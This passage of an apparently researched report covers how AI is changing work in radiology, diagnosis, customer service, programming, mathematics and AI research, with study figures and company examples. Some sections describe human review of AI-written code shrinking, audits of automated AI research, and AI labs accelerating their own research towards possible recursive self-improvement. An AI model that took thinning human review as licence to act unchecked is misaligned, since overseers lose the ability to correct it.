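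ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* went further, crediting AI with a 12% reduction in diagnoses in the years after screening. The confidence interval runs from a fall of 35% to a rise of 18%, so the evidence that AI is 12% better is much weaker than the evidence that it is no worse. The trial also did not measure breast cancer deaths or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have harmed the patient. Some of the extra cancers found in the AI group may be of this kind.

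In MASAI, software mostly replaced the second reader. Researchers in Norway used 30,724 past examinations from the national screening programme to study replacing the first reader too. If radiologists had read only the scans that the software rated as high-risk, most women's scans would have had no human reader. Human reading would have fallen by about 70%, and the programme would have missed 2.7% of the cancers it found at screening.

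A health service would have to publicly defend missing one cancer in 37, but it might also detect some cancers that radiologists overlook. In *Performance across different versions*, about 45% of the women with interval cancers had a mammogram with the highest risk score. Radiologists would not have caught all of these cancers even if they had seen the scores, because many high-scoring mammograms show no cancer and a doctor can look at a suspicious area and still clear it. Studies of past images cannot show how doctors would act on the scores, so a randomised trial like MASAI is stronger evidence.

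### Microsoft's simulated patients

A doctor diagnosing a patient also has to ask questions, choose tests and know when to stop. Microsoft's MAI-DxO attempts all of this in simulation. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the set-up and an early version of the system.

The researchers built a simulation from 304 difficult cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). A doctor or an AI system first sees two or three sentences about the patient. One case begins with a 52-year-old man in Argentina who has a fever and is short of oxygen. The doctor or AI can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a single final diagnosis. A separate language model holds the full case file and releases a finding only in reply to a specific request. If the real patient never had the requested test, the model makes up a plausible result, because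 answering "not available" would reveal that the test was not a step toward the diagnosis. Another model compares the final diagnosis with the published one, and the simulation adds up what the tests and visits would have cost.

MAI-DxO is a general-purpose language model instructed to play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diseases and another picks tests. A third argues against the leading theory, a fourth objects to expensive tests, and a fifth checks the panel's work for errors.

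In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working without the panel, focused on antibiotic toxicity, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and gave the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel considered poisoning inside the hospital from the first round, asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests, and reached the right diagnosis at a cost of $795.

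The panel instructions raised the accuracy of models from several companies by 11 percentage points on average. This supports Drexler's revised view that good instructions can turn a general model into a specialist. The computing cost about 15 cents a case.

Microsoft published newer results in *Science* in October 2026 and announced them in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026). MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of the NEJM cases. Physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them, according to *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (EconoTimes, 2026). On a separate set of more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

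The NEJM result understates how well hospitals diagnose patients. The journal picks cases because they are hard and instructive, and a family doctor who saw one would refer the patient to a specialist. Microsoft compared its system with individual physicians, not with a team of specialists. In the 2025 version, 17 of the 21 physicians worked in primary care and the other four were hospital generalists, and they spent about 12 minutes on each case. The emergency cases are closer to doctors' ordinary work, so the 33-point lead there is more impressive.

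### What a simulated case leaves out

The NEJM cases include no patients who are healthy or have a harmless complaint, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a disease in someone who has none. In family practice, where serious illness is uncommon, such errors could send many people for tests they do not need.

The simulated patient also answers every question in clear clinical language, while a real patient may forget an old illness or play down how much they drink. Nobody in the simulation has to feel for a swollen abdomen or notice that the patient has trouble walking into the room. Tests cause no pain and results arrive at once. The case ends with the diagnosis, before anyone has to choose a treatment and persuade the patient to accept it.

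A test using real patients' records addresses some of these objections. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston gave an OpenAI model the records of patients already treated in the emergency department. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes one patient whose heart inflammation the model correctly traced to a history of lupus, an autoimmune disease. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that the model's diagnosis was right or nearly right in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians.

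Adam Rodman, one of the senior researchers, said that the team had not tidied up the records beforehand and that he had expected the experiment to fail. The lead was only 12 points, much smaller than in Microsoft's simulations, although the two studies used different models and cases. Hospital staff had also already done part of the work by talking to the patients, examining them and writing the notes. The researchers stressed that their results do not show that hospitals can remove physicians from diagnosis, according to Scientific Frontline's *Study Suggests AI Is Good Enough at Diagnosing Complex Medical Cases* (2026).

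Microsoft plans a more demanding test at the same Boston hospital, in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and physicians will assess the same patients independently. The company has not given a start date.

### Why better accuracy has not removed the doctor

On accuracy alone, some results already favour leaving the doctor out. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which physicians scored 76% on written cases with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. This is a single trial of an old model on written cases only, but it weakens the common assumption that a doctor and a machine together must do better than either alone.

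Doctors are still needed partly because their job involves more than the tasks AI can do. Wu (2026) writes in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* that, besides finding abnormalities, radiologists relate the images to the rest of the patient's medical information, advise other physicians, perform procedures and make a judgement when the answer is unclear. Some of these are bottleneck tasks, meaning that machines cannot yet do them and a correct reading has little value without them. For instance, someone has to guide the needle in a biopsy.

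The law also keeps people in these roles. American federal rules require a qualified physician to interpret every mammogram, and Germany's screening programme requires two radiologists, as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* notes. A clinic that relied on software alone would be breaking such a rule, however accurate the software. Only people with a licence may practise medicine, so a machine usually needs a specific exemption before it can act alone.

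A radiologist who signs a report is also liable for it and has insurance against mistakes. Sánchez says that with AI, responsibility is spread among the developer, the hospital and the doctor who uses the system. A hospital that dropped the radiologist would have to bear more of the risk itself or find a developer willing to take it. The company behind the retinopathy software accepted that risk and bought malpractice insurance. This is easier for a developer whose product looks for one disease at a known error rate than for one whose product might be used on any scan.

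American insurers generally pay a doctor's fee for interpreting a scan. Software that only assists the doctor often earns no separate fee, so the hospital has to recover its cost through time saved or extra patients. In 2021, the American Medical Association introduced a billing code for automated eye screening, which allowed a fee for the retinopathy software's work. With such a fee, a company can plan a business around software that replaces the doctor in this task.

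Supporters of keeping the doctor also argue that a person will catch the machine's errors. The evidence for this is mixed. Doctors have reason to check, because some systems work badly outside the place where their developers tested them. One program that hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, scored 0.63 in an independent test on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But Sánchez also cites experiments in which wrong advice from AI made doctors much less accurate, an effect psychologists call automation bias. In another experiment, wrong advice misled physicians who had been trained to use AI.

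Relying on AI may also weaken the skill doctors need to check its work. In colonoscopy, doctors look inside the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A trial with 685 patients found that live AI assistance raised the share of examinations in which doctors found at least one from 40.4% to 54.8%. In a separate study, doctors who had routinely used AI found adenomas in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4% before AI was introduced. That study compared two periods, so other changes between them may have contributed to the drop. Wu worries that trainees could fail to develop the skill at all if AI handles the difficult images from the start, and proposes that they read each scan before seeing the software's answer. Without such practice, the human check could become a formality, and the case for paying for it would weaken.

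### Rising demand and new kinds of practice

Demand for scans has absorbed much of the time that AI saves. Jeff Chang, co-founder of the software company Rad AI, told Imaging Technology News that writing reports used to take 75% to 80% of a radiologist's day. Rad AI's product drafts the report's conclusion from the doctor's dictation, which the company says saves about an hour in a nine-hour shift. Even if that figure is right, a 12.5% rise in scans would use up that hour. Because hospitals already have unfilled posts, they can also use the time to clear backlogs or advertise fewer jobs, without any radiologist having to leave.

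The shortage therefore both softens displacement and hides it. MASAI's researchers gave staff shortages as a reason to adopt AI in screening, and while a shortage lasts, a 44% cut in scan reading looks like relief. Once the posts were filled, the same cut would reduce the number of radiologists a programme needs to hire. Young doctors would notice this before their older colleagues, because hospitals can cut training places without dismissing anyone.

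WKNO's *How AI is reshaping radiology* (2026) reports that new "AI-native" radiology practices, which organise their whole business around the software, claim to make radiologists more efficient and, in some cases, to diagnose patients better. If insurers pay the same fee for each scan, a practice whose radiologists read twice as many scans earns twice as much per doctor. Established practices would then have to match that productivity or accept lower profits. However, AI-native practices still employ radiologists, and their claims are not evidence that they could do without them.

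A few systems already have permission to act alone. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for a program that reports chest X-rays without a radiologist when it finds nothing abnormal. All other X-rays go to a doctor. In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The pilot covers about 190 common drugs and excludes controlled substances such as opioid painkillers. Physicians were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which the system could renew prescriptions in that class without a doctor's approval.

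In Utah a doctor still makes the original diagnosis and chooses the drug. The permission covers a routine decision that would otherwise take a doctor a few minutes. Oxipit's certificate also covers routine work, since normal chest X-rays are among the easiest for a radiologist to read. If regulators keep approving such decisions one at a time, doctors could lose most of their routine work while the law still requires a doctor for everything else.

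## Customer service: chatbots and call centres

Most companies can let software answer their customers without asking a regulator, whereas a hospital may need a doctor's signature by law. Mistakes are usually less harmful too, since someone who gets a wrong answer about a parcel can write again. Customer service therefore looked like one of the first kinds of work that AI would take over completely. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that customer support would be "totally gone". *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* (Sellers, 2026) compares his forecast with the outsourcing industry's continued growth in the Philippines.

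### From the first message to the refund

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop to say that a lamp arrived broken. An AI agent built on a language model works out what the customer wants, however they phrase it. It looks up the order in the shop's records, perhaps asks for a photograph, and checks the case against the shop's refund rules. If the rules allow a refund, the agent instructs the payment system to send the money and tells the customer when to expect it. The language model handles the conversation, but without access to the shop's other software, the agent could only explain how to ask for a refund.

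The company decides in advance what the AI agent may do alone. It might let the agent issue refunds of up to $100 but require it to pass larger claims to a person, along with the conversation so far. The agent may also transfer customers to a person when it can't identify the problem, or when they want an exception to the rules or ask for a human.

Taobao, the Chinese shopping site owned by Alibaba, receives about 400,000 requests a day for help after a purchase. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a chatbot and human workers share these requests. Customers start with the chatbot, which retrieves their order history and suggests solutions from a fixed list. If none of these solves their return, refund or delivery problem, they can move to a human worker in the same chat window.

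Software can also take over steps within a conversation that a person still leads. An adviser at the cosmetics company L'Oréal used to spend 10 minutes clicking through about 15 screens to issue a discount code, and now types a single request. The company's AI tools cut the time spent on each case by 64%, according to PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026). A company with such software could let customers type the request themselves, without an adviser.

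### Assisting workers and replacing them

The best-known study of AI in customer service, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), examined a tool that only advised the staff. The study followed 5,172 support workers, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions from small American businesses. The tool used GPT-3, a language model older than ChatGPT. It read each chat as it happened and suggested replies that the worker could use, edit or ignore.

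Workers received the tool at different times, mostly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21, so the researchers could compare the change in each worker's output with that of colleagues who did not have it yet. On average, the tool raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15%, from about 2 to 2.3. Less skilled and less experienced workers gained 30%. Workers who had the tool and two months' experience did as well as those without it who had more than six months' experience.

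The tool's developers trained it on past chats, giving extra weight to those of the best workers, so it could pass their habits on to beginners. The best workers gained little speed, and the quality of their chats fell slightly.

Ni and colleagues found a similar pattern when Alibaba gave a newer tool to randomly chosen workers. Chats became shorter and ratings rose, but customers were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days. The weakest workers improved most, while the top fifth got worse, with lower ratings and more repeat contacts. The tool may have disrupted how these top workers handled several chats at once.

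AI that assists workers affects employment differently from AI that replaces them. If each worker solves 15% more problems, a company with a fixed number of requests needs about 13% fewer workers, and a 15% rise in requests would keep them all busy. If an AI agent settles half of the requests alone and the rest take as long as before, the company needs only half as many workers unless requests double. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on wages or hiring, but they warned that firms might respond to productivity gains by employing more beginners or by developing systems that replace workers altogether.

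How much demand could grow is disputed. *Where Will Call Center Workers Go?*, an essay on an online forum, argues that the number of calls to answer is more or less fixed. It estimates that a call costs $2 to $10 with a human and pennies with an AI agent. Most people contact a company because something has gone wrong, and making calls cheaper doesn't cause more problems. A company might still use the savings to offer help at night or in more languages, which would bring in requests that nobody used to answer.

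### Fewer call centre jobs worldwide, more in the Philippines

Global call centre employment grew for more than a decade, peaked in December 2023, and has since fallen 5.3%, according to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data company Revelio Labs. Of the 70 quarters since 2009, only the latest eight had fewer workers than a year earlier, and the most recent drop was the steepest.

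The decline began in high-income countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, but that timing alone is weak evidence that AI caused it. A comparison within middle-income countries provides stronger evidence. Before ChatGPT, call centre employment there rose and fell with other office and administrative work. Since then, it has stalled or shrunk while other white-collar employment has kept growing. A general economic slowdown would probably have hurt both, so something specific to call centres must have changed. AI is a good candidate, though better self-service websites could also have reduced the number of calls.

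Companies intend to save money with AI. The call centre operator TP aims to save €150–170 million a year through a programme of AI and cost cuts. The chief executive of TaskUs, an outsourcing company, has said AI agents could reduce the cost of customer support by 25–50%.

Revelio Labs also traced where former call centre workers in middle-income countries went. Half of those who moved on took other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Only 10.8% reached the growing fields of technical support, software and data, and "customer success" (helping business clients get more from a product), where median pay rose by 7% to 13%.

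A fall of 5.3% may involve few dismissals, because people often leave this work. Industry estimates cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that 60% of contact centre workers leave each year. At that rate, a call centre that stopped hiring would lose 5% of its staff in about a month. Many of the people affected would be jobseekers it would otherwise have hired. The International Labour Organization has pointed out that in poorer countries, the office jobs most exposed to automation are often how women and young people enter stable work.

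Contact centre and business process companies in the Philippines, one of the world's largest suppliers of outsourced customer service, added about 60,000 workers in 2025, for a total of 1.68 million, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). The figures come from the industry itself, which has an interest in looking healthy, and they include work other than customer service. They also predate the steepest global fall.

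Both counts can be right. Suppose an American company with 1,000 call-centre workers at home gives half of their work to an AI agent and moves the other half to Manila. Employment falls by 500 worldwide but rises by 500 in the Philippines.

AI can also make it easier to move call-centre work abroad. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that their tool improved the English of workers abroad. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that companies can trade labour across borders more easily "when language can be traded more seamlessly". Sanas, a Californian company whose software makes offshore workers sound more American, says it has helped create thousands of jobs in India, according to eSkill's *AI is overtaking contact centers. What’s left for human agents?*. But relocation can't explain all of the decline, because Revelio Labs found call centres stalling or shrinking in middle-income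 countries too.

Growth in the Philippines also doesn't rule out displacement there, because a firm can cut some posts while adding others, and it might have hired more people without AI. The wider Philippine outsourcing industry employs about 1.9 million people. It originally aimed to employ 2.5 million by 2028, but its best case is now 2.14 million. Reaching that would take growth of about 4% a year, close to the 3.7% it achieved in 2025. The original target would have required 9.6%. The Straits Times attributes the reduction partly to the original target being too ambitious.

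American politics also threatens Philippine call centres. Proposals in Congress and at the Federal Communications Commission would discourage companies from moving call centres abroad, and clients may delay expansion before any new rule takes effect. A fall in Philippine employment would therefore not by itself show that automation was the cause.

*AI makes BPO easier, but workers fear what comes next* (Guanzon, 2026) found that AI helped business process outsourcing (BPO) workers in Davao City reply faster, correct their grammar and cope with heavy workloads. The workers also feared that it would eventually replace them.

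### Salesforce: from 9,000 support workers to 5,000

Salesforce, an American business software company, sells companies a system for building AI agents, called Agentforce, and also uses it to answer its own customers. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said on a podcast in 2025 that the company had reduced its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000, because "I need less heads". Salesforce employed about 76,000 people in total at the time, according to Outlook Business' *AI Agents Replaced 4,000 Customer Support Jobs at Salesforce*.

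According to Briefly's *4,000 Salesforce customer service jobs cut due to AI*, Benioff said that AI agents and human staff had each handled about 1.5 million conversations over the same period, with similar customer satisfaction scores. If AI took half the conversations, a staff cut of roughly 44% would be expected. The similar scores are less informative, because Agentforce passes complex cases to people. Staff therefore probably handled the harder half, and customers with difficult problems may be less satisfied however good the service is. Benioff also had a commercial reason to advertise the result, since Salesforce sells Agentforce.

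In a more cautious statement, the company said that support cases had declined and that it no longer needed to replace support engineers who left. It had also moved hundreds of employees into professional services, sales and customer success, according to Oneindia's *Salesforce Layoffs*. The 4,000 is therefore a fall in the number of support workers, and fewer people may have been dismissed. But these moves account for only part of the fall, and the company did not say in its statement how many of the others left by choice.

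Fortune (2026) reported in May that Salesforce had since kept recruiting salespeople. In August 2026 the company filed notice of 133 further job cuts, mostly in engineering, without mentioning AI, according to AlgeriaTech. For a company of this size, that is too few cuts to suggest that replacement had spread from support to engineering.

### Klarna: what the company reversed

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, is the usual example of a firm that replaced people with AI and regretted it. It stopped hiring in 2023. The next year it said that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service workers and handling two-thirds of customer conversations. Finextra reported that Klarna's workforce had fallen from 5,000 to 3,800 in a year as people left, and that its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, wanted to reach 2,000. Fortune (2024) reported that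 its workforce was down to 3,500 by December 2024.

In May 2025 Siemiatkowski said the cost-cutting had gone too far. He told Bloomberg that it had led to "lower quality", and promised that customers would always be able to reach a human. The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025) reports that the company began a trial with two people, who worked remotely and logged in when they wanted, as Uber drivers do. The long-term aim was to replace the few thousand customer service workers Klarna used through outside contractors.

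So the new recruits were meant to replace other people, and the plan did not reduce the work given to AI. A Klarna spokesperson called the trial a small test that did not "signal a reversal", according to Briefly's *As lucrative tech jobs vanish, one company is turning to gig work*. Klarna's headcount excludes contractors employed by other companies, so the fall from 5,000 to 3,500 mostly reflects its general hiring stop and is not a measure of how many customer service jobs the assistant removed.

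The role of Klarna's AI assistant grew after the supposed reversal. In November 2025 Siemiatkowski said it was doing the work of 853 full-time workers and had saved $60 million, according to Customer Experience Dive. Both figures are company estimates, and the first is the number of people Klarna says it would otherwise have needed. Klarna's workforce had fallen below 3,000 by then, Computer Weekly reported.

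Klarna continued to recruit people for customer service. In February 2026 Siemiatkowski said that it was asking its most enthusiastic customers to work part-time from home, and that satisfaction with them was "through the roof" (CX Foundation, 2026). He expects AI to provide cheap service for everyone, with human contact as the premium version, much as mass production made people value handmade furniture more. But handmade furniture is a small part of the furniture trade, and Klarna's new staff work part-time, picking up work when they log in.

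Klarna is now automating the customer's side as well. In November 2026 it announced a personal assistant for WhatsApp and iMessage, with tasks ranging from returns to restaurant bookings, and opened a waiting list (Klarna, *From returns to restaurant bookings*, 2026). A shopper with a broken lamp could have such an assistant make the complaint, and if the shop also used an AI agent, no person would need to take part in the conversation.

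## Software and research: AI agents in programming, mathematics and AI development

AI agents now write much of the software that connects chatbots to a shop's orders and payments. Programming suits them because an agent can run its own code to see whether it works, and companies can usually use the result without a regulator's approval. Mathematics and parts of AI research also suit them because a computer can often check the answer. If agents take over AI research, better systems could reach every other trade sooner.

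### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a customer support software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year. The measure was the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review, and merging it adds them to the product.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at this company from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. AI had written about 90% of that month's pull requests.

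Developers can meet a pull request target by splitting one change into three, but the researchers found little sign of this. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes increased faster than total pull requests. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the rise in pull requests.

AI's contribution to the increase is less certain. The researchers compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use, to roughly 1.5 times the old level. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once in early 2026. Better models and AI review tools may have caused some of it, so AI multiplied output by somewhere between 1.5 and 2.09 in total.

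The gain was 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and 12% in older ones, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. This may help explain why Joel Becker and colleagues found in 2025 that AI slowed experienced open-source programmers by 19%, since they were working on mature code. The company put no limit on its developers' spending on AI tools, so He and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound for the industry.

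By the formula used for the translation agency, a company whose developers double their output needs only half as many of them if demand stays flat. At this company, demand grew. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, faster than output per developer, which implies that more people were submitting code than before, including some managers who had returned to programming. A software company usually has a long list of features to add, so making code easier to produce can lead to more code instead of fewer programmers, at least for a while. The study did not track hiring, so it cannot show whether young programmers in particular are losing work.

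### Between the code and the product

Human reviewers could not keep up because the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, leaving about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The company moved much of the checking to software. The share of pull requests reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%.

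The share of pull requests that received a written comment from a human reviewer also fell, from 39% to 21%, and most of the additional reviews were approvals without comment. Even so, AI-written changes took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to merging.

Developers did not undo a larger share of changes afterwards, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. However, that share would not reflect code that works now but will be hard to maintain in three years.

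*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source AI projects across 224 organisations and finds less human review where there is more evidence of AI automation. AI-written pull requests typically had a review rate about 8 percentage points lower than other pull requests. The gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor, so a few prolific contributors probably account for much of it.

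In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied later steps in turning code into a product, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who took up an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until they finish a task.

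| Stage | What it counts | Output with AI tools (without = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | Text of the program | 17.3 |
| Files | Files that the developer changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | Saved bundles of related changes | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | Changes submitted for review | 2.5 |
| Repositories | Projects that the developer worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | Versions packaged for users | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work people still have to do, which is to review each change, decide whether it belongs in the product and prepare the release. These steps have sped up much less than writing code.

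Their model treats each stage as a combination of the previous stage's output and human effort. How far the total can grow depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can stand in for the other. They estimate it at 0.25, which is low. If both inputs have equal weight (an assumption made here only to keep the numbers simple), the model for one stage is

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3).

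When code and human effort are both 1, output is 1. Doubling the code without adding human effort raises output to 1.21. Unlimited code would raise it only to 1.26, because the people at that stage could handle no more. Several such stages in a row can reduce a very large gain in code to a small gain in finished software.

Part of the apparent loss may simply reflect how output is counted. AI tools can write long programs where a person would write short ones, so 17 times as many lines need not contain 17 times as much useful work. Thirty per cent more releases could also understate the gain, because a release can include more changes than it used to, and a developer who improves an existing project more often has no need to start another.

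More new apps appeared in three of the four marketplaces the researchers studied, with the sharpest rises on the Apple App Store and the Chrome Web Store. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four, and more of them failed to reach a modest audience. Either the additional apps were poor or people had no time to find and try them, and the data don't show which. The marketplaces also exclude software that companies build for internal use, which can be valuable with only ten users.

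Together, the two studies describe programmers who produce much more code and whose work shifts to deciding what to build and whether to accept the code. Those tasks protect programmers' jobs only as long as people keep doing them, and at the company that He and colleagues studied, software took over much of the reviewing within months.

### Mathematics: proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians can leave most of the reviewing of proofs to computers. Lean is a language for writing proofs in such detail that a computer can check every step. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the 17-million-line proof with Claude, the company's AI, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*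 (2026). The Lean community certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks.

Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The human contribution therefore came mainly in the earlier stages, when a specialist's sense of which routes are promising is most useful, and Claude did more of the work as the route became clear.

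A computer can confirm that each step of the proof follows from the last, but a person has to confirm that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis and not an easier claim. Mathematicians will also want to understand why the theorem is true, and nobody can read a proof of 17 million lines. A 76,000-line version appeared five days later, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed it with computer checks.

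Dozens of AI agents wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days under a single researcher, according to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). The researcher's role resembled a manager's. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had already proved it in the 1990s, so the agents' task was to produce a complete proof that a computer could verify.

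Both projects still had a person in charge, but one person was enough for detailed work that would once have occupied a team. The effect on mathematicians' jobs is harder to predict than the effect on programmers' jobs, partly because universities also pay mathematicians to teach.

### How METR measures the length of tasks

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress with the time horizon. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced it as the length of task, in human working time, that an AI model completes half the time. Skilled people first do a set of tasks, mostly in software, while the researchers time them. The models then attempt the same tasks. In the standard analysis, the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

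chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵏ),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's time horizon and *k* describes how steeply success falls. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. A horizon of five hours does not mean that the model works for five hours. It may finish in minutes what takes a person five hours.

The time horizon of AI agents, the length of task they can finish measured by how long it takes a person, was about an hour in March 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put it at roughly 12 hours by early 2026, with a plausible range of 5 to 66. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that by November 2026 the newest models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that horizons were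 doubling about every 3.6 months, which would multiply them by ten in a year. At the rate seen from 2019 to 2025, a doubling every seven months, they would roughly triple in a year.

The speed of this progress is better established than any particular model's time horizon. In the January 2026 version of its tests, METR (2026) measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that uncertainty about human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With that uncertainty, an estimated horizon of one 40-hour working week could be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours.

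Equal ratios between time horizons may not be equal steps in difficulty either. Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and concluded that going from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

A 50% success rate is a serious limitation for an employer, because someone has to check which tasks failed. The investor Ramez Naam used internal data from OpenAI and Google DeepMind to estimate horizons at an 80% success rate on tasks that employees had actually assigned. His estimates were about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, according to Faisal. Extrapolating METR's chart would have given figures 41 and 33 times higher. Real assignments are often vaguer than test tasks and often depend on unwritten knowledge.

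METR also tested models on tasks that need judgement. It asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving at judgement tasks too. Faisal notes that METR rated the best test designs as borderline, whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below the standard.

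The gap exists partly because of how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well when a program can check the answer within seconds, but it is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, which may take a year to prove right or wrong. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics and warned that it might not extend to work that is harder to check.

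### AI agents inside AI companies

OpenAI has published two accounts of how its researchers use agents, both titled *Research acceleration*. One, published in September 2026, announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. This figure compares running time, and an agent may produce more or less in an hour than a person does.

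Agents had also begun to take over a task that researchers did for one another, though nobody lost a job over it. Several teams used to hold regular sessions to help colleagues fix their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team ended its sessions and spent the time on other improvements.

OpenAI's November account, *Research acceleration* (2026), measures how often agents finished the tasks researchers gave them. In October, agents completed without help an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

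Results depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems over days or weeks, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing serving code, the software that runs finished models for users. A monitoring agent can compare readings with expected values, whereas serving code has to be correct, fast, cheap to run and compatible with a large existing system. The older code at the company that He and colleagues studied may have posed a similar difficulty.

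These rates are an imperfect measure of ability because researchers choose what to delegate. OpenAI reports that researchers now delegate more complex tasks, which would hold the success rate down. They may also have learned to avoid tasks that agents usually fail. The human times are only estimates.

The agents are also an expensive way to replace researchers. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, up from just over $600 in August. A company will pay that for someone whose work might improve a product with hundreds of millions of users, but few translation agencies would pay as much for each translator.

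People at OpenAI still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to train larger models or release them. Very little of what the agents produced was high-level planning. In the six months before the September account, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

Anthropic gave METR, an independent evaluator, access to internal data. METR found that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI doing AI research probably caused most of the increase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the findings and considers them alarming. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI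 R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning.

### Why automated AI research would affect other industries

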